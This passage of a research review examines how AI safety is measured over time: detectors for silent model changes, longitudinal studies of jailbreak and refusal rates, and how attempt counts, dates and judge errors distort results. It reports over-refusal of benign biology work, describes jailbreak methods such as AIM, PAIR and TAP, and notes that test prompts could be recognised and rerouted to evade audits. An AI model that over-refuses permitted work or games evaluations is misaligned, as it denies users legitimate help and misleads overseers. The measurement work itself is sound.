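The method is good at detecting a hidden system prompt that jailbreaks the model. Its statistical power averaged between 0.86 and 0.90 as the share of requests sent to the altered model varied from none to all. Average power was between 0.39 and 0.64 for models quantized to 4 bits, and 0.13 or less for 8 bits. The prompts come from real conversations, so a provider would find it hard to spot the audit and treat it differently. But the tester needs the model's weights, so the method can't be used on Claude, Gemini or most of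 OpenAI's models.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that needs neither weights nor log probabilities. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature near zero, the answer to such a prompt varies, but a small change to the weights can break the tie and make the answer fixed. The same change would have no visible effect on a prompt with one clearly most likely token, because the model would still output that token every time.

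1. The tester sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The researchers call these border inputs.
2. The tester sends five border inputs 50 times each and records how often each answer appears.
3. At every later check, the tester sends the same five prompts three times each and compares the mix of answers with the record.

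If two tokens are still perfectly tied, all three answers will be the same token with probability $2 \times (1/2)^3 = 1/4$. A tester who relied on one prompt and treated a missing token as a change would therefore raise a false alarm in a quarter of checks. Averaging over five prompts helps, as does waiting to see whether the difference lasts. On a version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, while Model Equality Testing, adapted to zero temperature, reached 0.88 at $67 a year.

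B3IT requires the tester to control the temperature, so it can't run as designed on Gemini 3.8 Flash or the October 2026 version of Anthropic's API. It also fails when a model reasons before answering and the API hides the reasoning, because the tester never sees the first token.

A newer text-only method does work on recent closed models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, using five such prompts repeated 50 times each. Each model's choices follow a stable pattern, so the counts act as a signature. The test separated 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models with cost estimates. However, the researchers were looking for resellers who swap one model for another, which is a much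 larger change than a light round of extra training.

### What the detectors found on live services

Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download the original weights and host them unchanged.

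Open-weight models also made up most of the sample, because the study could include only endpoints that returned log probabilities. Even allowing for that, they changed more often. The seven providers that served them had about one suspected change per endpoint per year, compared with about one per endpoint every four years for OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure combined. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none.

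The researchers asked some of the providers about changes they had found by July 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed what had changed, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 37 changes were real updates to a model.

The count also depends on a cautious rule. The researchers reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An $S$ of 1.0 means that the log probabilities moved by an average of 1, and a move of that size makes a token about 2.7 times more or less likely. The shift of 0.25 in the invented example wouldn't have counted. The study probably missed many small changes, and OpenAI's count of zero means only that it had no large changes on the prompt "x".

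Later studies have had a little more confirmation of the changes they detected. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues ran B3IT on 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One matched a changelog entry from Together AI, which had redirected a Mistral model to an entirely different one with twice as many parameters. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

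### False alarms from repeated testing

A test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is run on an unchanged model. If a tester runs it every month for a year, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. If the tester runs it every hour, they should expect about 438 false alarms a year.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a common industry method in a system that monitors AI judges. The method repeats a test at the 5% significance level on a rolling window each time a new result arrives, and it raised false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. The usual corrections for multiple tests don't fit well because neighbouring windows share most of their data. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) proposes using simulations to set a threshold that limits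 the chance of any false alarm within a moving period, such as the past month.

Li and Leshin's group use another solution, which works like a bet. The tester starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. As long as nothing changes, the expected total stays at $1 or less, and the chance of the actual total ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check every hour and raise the alarm when the total reaches $20, while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm to at most 5%.

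Evidence of a small change builds up slowly. Leshin and colleagues' monitor caught most deliberate changes at the next hourly check, but it took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

### Changes that don't matter, and changes that don't show

Even a correct alarm may have nothing to do with safety, as with Parasail's new hardware. In the 2025 field study, one of the 37 suspected changes was probably only a change in how the software displayed tokens, since the probabilities stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues traced another alarm to a space that a host had dropped from the start of each answer. Model Equality Testing had distinguished the host's Mistral model from the original with full confidence, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers put the space back.

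The size of a detected change isn't a good guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between pairs of endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in how much their scores on coding problems differed. Nobody has published the same comparison for refusals or jailbreaks. The link may well be weaker there, because a developer can change how a model handles a few dangerous topics without altering much else.

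The opposite error, missing a real change, is worse for a safety series. A detector that sends the letter "x" measures only how the system handles that input. If the provider adds a classifier that blocks questions about pathogens, or a router that sends distressed users to another model, "x" still reaches the same model and the log probabilities don't change. Even a detector that sends Wikipedia passages would probably have missed the retraining of Fable 5's biology classifier.

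A tester can cover this gap by adding harmful and borderline prompts to the ones the detector sends. Model Equality Testing allows this because it works with any prompts and can compare verdicts, such as "refused" or "complied", instead of tokens. But verdicts carry less information than full answers, so the test needs more of them. Sending harmful prompts every hour is also more likely to trigger the provider's misuse monitoring.

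Providers could also deliberately hide a change by recognising the test prompts and sending them to the old model. A fixed one-letter prompt is easy to recognise. There is no evidence that any provider has done this to a safety study.

### What a detector adds to a safety series

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) notes that providers do not date the changes they make to a model under an unchanged name. A detector can approximately date some of these changes while the tester still has time to respond.

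Suppose a team tests a pinned snapshot with 200 harmful requests every January, and its detector raises an alarm on 14 March. The team can repeat the test that week with the same requests, attacks and judge. If the attack success rate has clearly changed, the team has a likely date for the break and can check the provider's changelog for an explanation. If it hasn't, the team can record the alarm and continue the series, although 200 requests are too few to detect a shift of a few percentage points.

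Without a detector, a team whose results shift has to guess afterwards whether the model changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` to evaluate AI agents. The main effect averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May 2026, but was exactly zero in all eight runs of the same protocol in June. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. It may be right, but a fault in the experiment's own software could also produce eight exact zeros. An independent detector running on the same snapshot in those weeks would have helped to tell which explanation was correct.

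When a detector finds no change, the result is harder to interpret, because the change may have been too small for it to detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that none of the earlier studies of behavioural drift it reviews states how small a change it could have measured. A team can find this limit by making changes of known size to an open-weight model and checking which ones its detector catches. It can then report, for example, that the detector would have caught most fine-tuning of that model but not a new filter on biology questions. The safety tests themselves would have to catch the filter.

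## What have studies that followed safety over time found?

The studies so far don't support a general claim that AI models are becoming safer or less safe. Some models became harder to jailbreak from one release to the next and others became easier, while refusals of harmless requests have risen in some cases and fallen in others. Most of this research compares successive releases, and much less of it retests the same model name month after month, which is needed to catch the silent changes described above.

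### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In mid-2023 OpenAI's API offered March and June snapshots of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked all four the same 100 sensitive questions and labelled every answer by hand. They then repeated the questions with AIM, a jailbreak that tells the model to play an unfiltered and amoral chatbot. AIM had the most votes on a website that collected ChatGPT jailbreaks.

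| Questions answered directly | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with AIM | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with AIM | 100% | 96% |

The questions, the jailbreak and the sampling temperature stayed the same, and only the snapshot changed. GPT-4's fall under AIM is far too large to be due to chance. Even if we treat the two months as separate samples of questions, the 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 35 to 59 points. GPT-3.5's changes amount to only six questions in one row and four in the other, so they are weak evidence of a real change.

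The design therefore supports only the claim that GPT-4's June snapshot declined more of these questions and resisted the AIM jailbreak better than the March snapshot did. OpenAI could easily have trained the model against such a popular attack, and a new attack might have worked as well as AIM did in March.

The researchers also measured something closer to over-refusal by giving the models 1,506 multiple-choice questions from opinion polls. GPT-4's response rate dropped from 97.6% to 22.1% between March and June. When asked about America's future importance in the world, the March version picked an answer, while the June version replied that it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27% of its answers changed. To see how much of that was chance, the researchers ran each GPT-3.5 version twice. The answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and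 7.0% for the June version.

Most public attention went to the paper's results on mathematics and code, which many readers took as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that readers had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of ability. In the paper's first version, the test of whether numbers were prime used only primes, so a model's score could fall from almost 100% to almost zero if its habitual answer changed from "prime" to "not prime". The coding test also counted any program wrapped in formatting marks as a failure, even if the program worked.

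The revised paper supports much of this. After adding 500 non-primes, Chen and colleagues still found that GPT-4's accuracy fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, but the June version called almost every number composite. Between the two versions, the share of code answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, but with the formatting marks removed from the same answers, it rose from 52% to 70%.

### More refusals of harmless biology

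*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and 16 other models in May 2026. It used 141 protein-design prompts in 47 sets of three, with only the target changing within a set. One set asks for a protein that binds tightly to a human protein (benign), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline), or a bacterial toxin under US security controls (dual-use). Each model received each prompt five times with the same one-line system prompt, and three AI judges classified the answers.

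| Refusal rate | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Based on the majority of the five attempts at each prompt, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave the same verdict on all 141 prompts. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that the earlier versions had answered, and answered none that they had refused. Of the 23, 21 were benign and two were borderline. If the versions were alike, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 23 going the same way would be about one in four million.

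Because the researchers tested all three versions in the same month with the same prompts and judges, a change in the test can't explain the difference. The result is strong evidence that anyone using Opus 4.7 through Anthropic's API in May 2026 got more refusals on ordinary protein design than they would have with Opus 4.6.

The cause may lie outside the model. About 99.8% of the Anthropic refusals fell under one reason, safety policy, and Weidener and colleagues interpret their results as describing Anthropic's whole access path, including any filters, rather than the weights alone. Among the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.3% of benign attempts, within about a percentage point of both earlier Opus versions. Rates this close would be unlikely across three models unless a shared filter produced most of the refusals. If so, Opus 4.7 may have come with a stricter filter.

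The paper calls the change "a calibration regression, not a safety improvement". The regression is well supported for these prompts, but the test can't rule out a safety improvement, because all three versions already refused every dual-use prompt. The researchers also didn't try jailbreaks. A stricter filter might stop disguised requests that the earlier one let through, and this benchmark would still record only the regression.

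Extrapolating the trend from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 would also have been a mistake, because Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter that August.

### Refusals tracked every two weeks

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that comes closer to producing a real time series. It covers 421 topics, most from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects, plus 20 that Chinese censors suppress heavily. The researchers matched the topics to 3,121 Wikipedia pages and froze each page at one version. About every two weeks, a script sends each model "repeat after me" followed by a page's text, and counts a refusal if the reply contains a phrase from a list or the API returns a refusal code.

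Average refusal rates in summer 2025 were 1.2% for GPT-5, 2.5% for DeepSeek in English, 2.7% for DeepSeek in Chinese and 3.9% for GPT-4.1. Low rates are desirable for an encyclopedia. The main exception was topics that are sensitive in China, where DeepSeek refused about 31% of pages.

The script also sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate classifier that flags harmful text. The endpoint flagged 89 or 90 of 3,774 entries in every complete run from late June to the start of September. (There are more entries than pages because some pages belong to several topics.) The steady count suggests that the pages and the collection code weren't drifting, but it doesn't test the list of refusal phrases, which the endpoint doesn't use.

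Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such rise. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI might have been responding to pressure over the war in Gaza, but acknowledge that they can't establish this.

The evidence for any change is weak. A topic has at most ten pages, so the rise amounts to roughly four pages, and the script tried each page once per run. Over the study, GPT-4.1 refused 173 pages on some occasions and repeated them on others. With 421 topics, a few would probably jump by this much by chance. The run of 18 August was also incomplete, with 2,650 entries instead of 3,774, so the two percentages may not describe the same pages. The one-letter tests that Chauvin and colleagues ran on GPT-4.1 that August detected no shift, but they would have missed a change confined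 to one subject.

The researchers had better evidence of a change on abortion, where GPT-5's refusal rate rose from 0% to 20% in early September and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. They sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused the unrelated page "Skilled worker". It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and sidestepped the request the other 12 times. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had not refused that page in any earlier run. A page with a 75% chance of refusal would get through three single attempts only about 2% of the time, which suggests a real change. But nobody had run the same 100 repeats in August, so there is no equally precise figure for GPT-4.1's earlier behaviour.

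### Breaks inside AI Watchman

Some of the movement in the AI Watchman charts probably comes from how the system counts refusals. The researchers built each model's list of refusal phrases from its first set of replies. If a model later starts declining in different words, the script will miss those refusals and the rate will appear to fall. Such a change is plausible, since the move from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 required an almost entirely new list. The count also leaves out replies that avoid the task without saying so, such as a neutral summary in place of the requested text, and OpenAI was deliberately moving its models towards such replies.

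A second rule changed on 15 August 2025. From then on, when a model replied that a page was too long to repeat, the script cut the text to its first 19,000 characters and tried again. It recorded a refusal only if the shorter version also failed. In July, any page that passed on the second attempt would have counted as a refusal.

AI Watchman also charts refusals by an imitation of ChatGPT, which combines the moderation endpoint with a GPT model. The researchers used GPT-4.1 for July and GPT-5 from August on. The chart shows a large drop in refusals at the switch, which they present as confirming OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less. But the model, the phrase list and the treatment of long pages all changed at nearly the same time, so the chart can't separate their effects.

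Even after the retries, 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals included the length of the text as a reason, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Excluding those refusals leaves average refusal rates of about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. If these explanations are accurate, the newer model refused less often because of length, but hardly less often because of sensitive subjects. The explanations may not be accurate, though, because GPT-4.1 refused a page on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long yet repeated more than 380 longer entries.

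Incomplete runs also distorted refusal rates, most clearly for DeepSeek. It refused 96 of 3,774 English entries (2.5%) on 14 August and 69 of 1,480 (4.7%) in an incomplete run on 29 August. DeepSeek changed its verdict on only seven English pages during the whole study, so the mix of pages in the incomplete run must account for nearly all of the rise.

These weaknesses have a lot to do with money. One run cost about $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. The researchers estimate that repeating every prompt often enough to put error margins on each point could raise the cost a hundredfold. A cheaper compromise would be to repeat a small random set of pages at every run, so that a tester who notices a jump already has a good estimate from before it.

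### Jailbreaks across model generations

In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested how well models resist deliberate misuse, which refusals of encyclopedia pages reveal little about. They used one set of forbidden questions and three automated attacks on dated versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and on several generations of two open-weight families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. GPTfuzz randomly changes jailbreaks that people have written. PAIR uses a second language model to revise the prompt based on the target's replies, and TAP does the same while exploring several lines of revision at once. All three adapt to the model under attack, so the prompts differed across versions even though the attack methods were the same.

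Newer versions were sometimes harder to jailbreak and sometimes easier. The last of the three GPT-4o versions resisted the attacks better than the earlier two. GPT-3.5 became more resistant in its November 2023 version and less resistant in the next one, from January 2024. Of the four GPT-4 versions, the one from January 2024 did best against all three attacks, but its April successor did worst against GPTfuzz. Among the Qwen models, the newest small one was harder to jailbreak than its predecessors, but the newest 32-billion-parameter one was easier. The Llama results are harder to interpret because they mix chat models with raw ones not trained to follow instructions and refuse.

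This supports the claim that later releases in these families weren't reliably more resistant to these attacks. A hosted GPT-4 model judged the answers, which is a weakness if it made more mistakes on some models' answers than on others'.

Liu and colleagues also ran weekly tests, starting in January 2024, but to save time they measured only whether misleading wording made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mislabel text. GPT-3.5's scores shifted in the week of 12 to 19 February. OpenAI had switched `gpt-3.5-turbo` to a new version on 16 February. The weekly tests detected the switch, but they didn't include jailbreaks, so they don't show how it affected safety.

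In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) kept the prompts fixed instead. Twenty-six professional red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, wrote 726 prompts, half with text only and half with text and an image. The researchers sent the prompts to four models and later to four successors, and paid annotators rated how harmful each answer was.

| Attack success rate | All prompts | With an image | Text only |
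|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix and match the changes it reports between generations. The main text gives different results for the first phase, including a 4.3% success rate for text-only attacks on GPT-4o. That rate would mean text-only attacks became about six times as successful against GPT-5, whereas the appendix shows a slight fall.

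The annotators changed as well. Seventeen people rated the first set of answers and twelve rated the second, and the second panel didn't re-rate any of the old answers. If the second panel was stricter, that alone would make the new models look worse. In the paper's statistical model, the standard error is 0.06 or 0.07 when GPT-4o is compared with another model from the first phase, but about 0.24 when it is compared with a model from the second phase, probably because that comparison depends on the two panels being equally strict on average.

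This objection applies to only part of the result. A stricter panel would tend to push every family in the same direction, but GPT and Claude went up while Pixtral and Qwen went down. The gap between Pixtral and Claude narrowed from 53 points to 36. So Ford and colleagues have fairly good evidence that the families moved closer together, and that Claude was the hardest to attack and Pixtral the easiest in both phases, but weaker evidence that Claude itself became less safe.

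### Hours to find a jailbreak

The best-known sign of improvement comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares how long the institute's experts took to find a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across a range of harmful requests, in two models released six months apart. They needed about 10 minutes for the first model and about 7 hours for the second.

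Measuring the time to a jailbreak has an advantage over counting successes because it reflects how much effort an attacker needs. The experts eventually broke both models, so a test that only checked whether a universal jailbreak existed would have scored them the same.

It's also a very noisy measure, because finding a jailbreak involves luck. Suppose that each figure came from a single search, and that a searcher is equally likely to succeed in any given minute. If the two models were in fact equally hard to break, the chance that the second search would take at least $r$ times as long as the first is

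$$P = \frac{1}{1+r}$$

Seven hours is 42 times as long as ten minutes. If there had been no real increase, the chance of a ratio at least that large would be about 2.3%. A real increase is therefore likely, but under the same statistical assumptions the 95% interval for its size runs from just over 1-fold to about 1,600-fold. Several independent searches per model would narrow that interval considerably. If the experts learned from the first model, they should have been faster on the second, and the true increase would be larger than the measured one.

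The comparison also shows only that safeguards can become much harder to break within six months, since two models are too few to establish a trend for the industry.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from counting different things as safety. A stricter filter can reduce harmful answers but also refuse more legitimate work. Claude Opus's overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9%. Someone who measured only that rate might have reported a safer model, while biologists with harmless projects would have seen a decline. When a developer tries to reduce over-refusal, harmful answers can increase. The newer GPT and Claude models in the image study refused outright much less often than the older ones, which gave them more chances to say something harmful.

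Even two measures of jailbreak resistance can disagree about the same answers. Liu and colleagues report, among other figures, how much of a model's refusal rate disappears under attack:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{\text{refusal rate without attack} - \text{refusal rate under attack}}{\text{refusal rate without attack}}$$

If an old model refuses 50% of forbidden questions asked plainly and 40% under attack, its relative drop is 20%. If a new model refuses 100% and 70%, its relative drop is 30%. By this measure the new model is less robust, even though it refuses more often under attack. Similarly, the latest of the small Qwen models refused more than its predecessors both with and without an attack, but had the largest drop.

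Results also depend on the attacker. AIM was a single public prompt that a developer could train against directly. PAIR and TAP generate new prompts for each target, and human experts can invent methods that neither program would produce. A model could easily become more resistant to a fixed prompt like AIM while staying just as vulnerable to the other attacks. The form of the request also affects the results. For GPT, the success rate of attacks with images tripled between generations while that of text-only attacks fell slightly, so a text-only study would have shown a small improvement.

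Sometimes a single update improves a model in one respect and worsens it in another. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 20,000 examples of safe behaviour. It became better at resisting all three jailbreaks but worse at three ordinary classification tasks. This may partly explain why the GPT-3.5 version that resisted jailbreaks best was also the easiest to mislead in the labelling tests.

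Finally, a trend across generations depends on which model a study treats as the successor. Pixtral Large is much bigger than Pixtral 12B, so the fall in Pixtral's attack success rate could reflect the difference in size as much as any progress in safety. A customer who needed a small, cheap model might never have switched to Pixtral Large, and a study that compared small models with each other might have found no fall.

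## When does a change in a jailbreak or refusal rate reflect a change in the model?

A change in a measured rate reflects a change in the deployed system only if both measurements estimate the same quantity with the same errors. If testers change how they attack the system or count results, they are often measuring a different quantity. Even if the test stays the same, its errors can change because a judge's accuracy depends on the answers it grades.

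### What an attack success rate estimates

In a drug trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment might survive for three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Doctors want to know what this implies for future patients. The 65% is an estimate, and the survival rate among everyone who might take the drug is the estimand, the quantity it is meant to estimate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply the same reasoning to jailbreaks. A team that counts 24 successes in 200 attacks has an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds. That probability has no definite value until the team specifies three things:

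- **Success criteria:** which responses count as harmful, as an ideal expert would decide it.
- **A distribution of goals:** the whole range of harmful requests that the team's 200 are supposed to represent.
- **Attack conditions:** what the attacker knows, which tools and access they have, and how many tries they get.

The researchers set two conditions for comparing rates. Conceptual coherence means that the estimands are comparable. For example, three-year survival on one drug isn't comparable to two-year survival on another, however many patients take part. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures its estimand, so the requests have to represent the intended goals and the judge has to apply the intended criteria.

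Prompts used to measure jailbreaks often ask for things that aren't clearly harmful. One published set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Models tested on this set complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues checked its ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found only one where answering would clearly violate the policy. If a provider allowed its model to answer more questions about dating, the attack success rate on this set would rise.

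### One attempt or ten

If each attempt at a request works with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each jailbreak attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 65% of the time. A team that counts single attempts would therefore report a 10% success rate, while a team that allows ten attempts would report 65% for an equally vulnerable model.

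A smaller change in the number of attempts could explain the fall from 20% to 12% in this report's opening example. If the team made five attempts per request in the first year, a 20% success rate implies that each attempt worked about 4.4% of the time. At that rate, three attempts per request would succeed on 12.5% of requests.

That calculation assumes every request is equally likely to succeed. If one request in ten always works and the rest never do, the rate is 10% whether each request is tried once or ten times. So a team can't convert old results to a new number of attempts unless it knows how success varies between requests.

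Sampling settings can also change the variation. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature on two Llama 2 models, the single-attempt rate stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A provider that overrides a tester's temperature setting could change a many-attempts rate in the same way.

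Published comparisons have mixed success rates from a single try with success rates from many tries. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for their own attack and 31% for a rival, but they selected from 392 responses to each request for their attack and used only one for the rival. With 392 tries, even a request with a 1% chance per try succeeds 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% success on a Llama 2 model without a jailbreak by sending each harmful request 50 times at a high temperature.

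### Attacks that age

Models tend to get better at resisting a fixed set of attacks because developers can train on those attacks, as OpenAI may have done with the AIM jailbreak. A jailbreak that was new in January 2025 showed what a well-informed attacker might try that month. A team that sends the same text in 2027 mostly learns whether developers have fixed a problem they have known about for two years.

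*JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that the methods generally succeeded less often on newer models. It attributes this trend to better safety training, though the trend may not hold for new methods.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK* that jailbreak prompts often reuse fixed patterns, which makes them easier to detect. A defence that learns those patterns could stop new prompts that resemble old ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the safety filter Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on public prompts and 33.8% on new ones. Familiarity with public test material may partly explain the gap, but the new prompts were also subtler, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of familiarity alone.

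If a team always tests with the best current attack, its jailbreak rate can rise on a snapshot whose weights haven't changed, because attackers improve too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites evidence that attackers who know how a defence works can get past most existing guardrails. The higher rate would correctly reflect a growing danger to the public, but the team couldn't conclude that the model had become worse.

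A more capable model can also be easier to attack for reasons unrelated to its safety training. *JailMeter* notes that small models sometimes resist complex jailbreaks because they can't follow the instructions.

Testers can slow the ageing by keeping their prompts private. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a private official test set. It also separates the harmful requests from the attacks applied to them, so testers can replace an old attack and keep the requests. Prompts for a hosted model can't be fully private, though, because the provider receives every prompt the testers send.

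### The date in the system prompt

Some attack conditions change without anyone intending it. Many open-weight models come with a template that inserts the current date into the system prompt, so running the same test files on different days sends different prompts.

In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) reran 786 jailbreak prompts that had worked on Llama 3.2 3B with the date set to 26 April 2026. With the same date, every response was identical. With eight other dates between 2024 and 2026, 15% to 32% of the jailbreaks failed. They also tested six models on 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and none of the plausible dates significantly changed how often any model refused.

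The jailbreak result looks more dramatic partly because the experiment used only prompts that had already worked, so the success rate started at 100% and could only fall. Some of the prompts that failed in April, which the experiment left out, would presumably work on another date. On ordinary benchmarks, switching between two plausible dates changed whether a model answered correctly on a median of 6.6% of questions, but accuracy moved by only about two points because most of the changes cancelled out. Changes may cancel out similarly in an overall attack success rate. But a team that saves its successful jailbreaks and retests only those should expect the success rate to fall even if the model stays the same.

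Zahran and colleagues checked 11 evaluation toolkits and leaderboards and found that none fixes the date by default. Their jailbreak results come from two small Llama models. With a hosted model, a tester usually can't see whether the provider adds a date.

Fixing every visible setting still leaves some noise. *SafeStart* (2026) reran seven unchanged models on 472 harmful requests with the prompts in a different order, and the attack success rate moved by as much as 2.75 points.

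### How judge errors change the rate

A judge can miss a harmful answer or raise a false alarm on a harmless one. If it does each at a constant rate, then on average

**observed rate = (1 − miss rate) × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)**

Suppose the true attack success rate stays at 10%. A judge that misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would produce a measured rate of 0.90 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5%. A judge that misses 20% and wrongly flags 2% would produce 0.80 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 9.8%. A team that switched from the first judge to the second would report that attack success had fallen by more than a quarter.

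When successful attacks are rare, a judge's false alarms distort the jailbreak rate more than its misses do, because there are many more harmless answers to misjudge. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a perfectly safe system has a measured jailbreak rate of 5%. If each request is tried ten times and one flagged answer counts as a jailbreak, the measured rate rises to about 40%, assuming the judge's errors are independent.

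Editing a judge's instructions can cause a break in the measured rate, even if the judge is highly accurate. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compared two versions of a judge's rubric on 624 responses that its authors had reviewed. The revision cut false alarms from 9.3% to 2.3% and raised misses from 0.3% to 0.8%. If the true rate stayed at 10%, the revision would lower the observed rate from about 18% to about 12%. The judge's overall accuracy rose only from 96.0% to 98.6%, so a team that tracked accuracy alone might have thought the edit too small to matter.

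### How much judges disagree

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight AI judges the same 900 responses to jailbreak prompts and the same rubric. The judges could label a response as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. Six of the results were:

| Judge | Complied | Did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 54.8% |
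| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 58.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 61.2% |

The small judges tended to label harmful answers as evasions, especially answers written as fiction or history. On a second set of 900 responses, Llama 3.1 8B labeled none as compliant, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78% of the labels because most of the responses were clear refusals. A judge can therefore have a high agreement rate without ever detecting a successful attack.

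Decisions about the rubric also affected the measured rates. After labelling had begun, Bin Safi decided how to label some unclear cases, such as when a model is asked how to steal card data and explains how to protect it instead. These decisions, along with reconciling some labels, raised the non-refusal rate from 42.3% to 58.7% with Claude Opus 5 as the judge, but barely changed the compliance rate.

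Judges don't always differ this much. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded about 3,150 responses in ten languages. GPT-4o labelled about 13% unsafe, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled about 15%. Switching between them would hardly affect a finding that attack success had halved, but it could easily create or hide a two-percentage-point trend.

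Replacing a judge with its next version can also change the scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested three such upgrades, though on research proposals rather than safety answers. The new Qwen judge was more lenient than the old one, and the new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Adjusting the average can correct for a judge that has become uniformly more lenient, but it can't restore distinctions that the new judge no longer makes.

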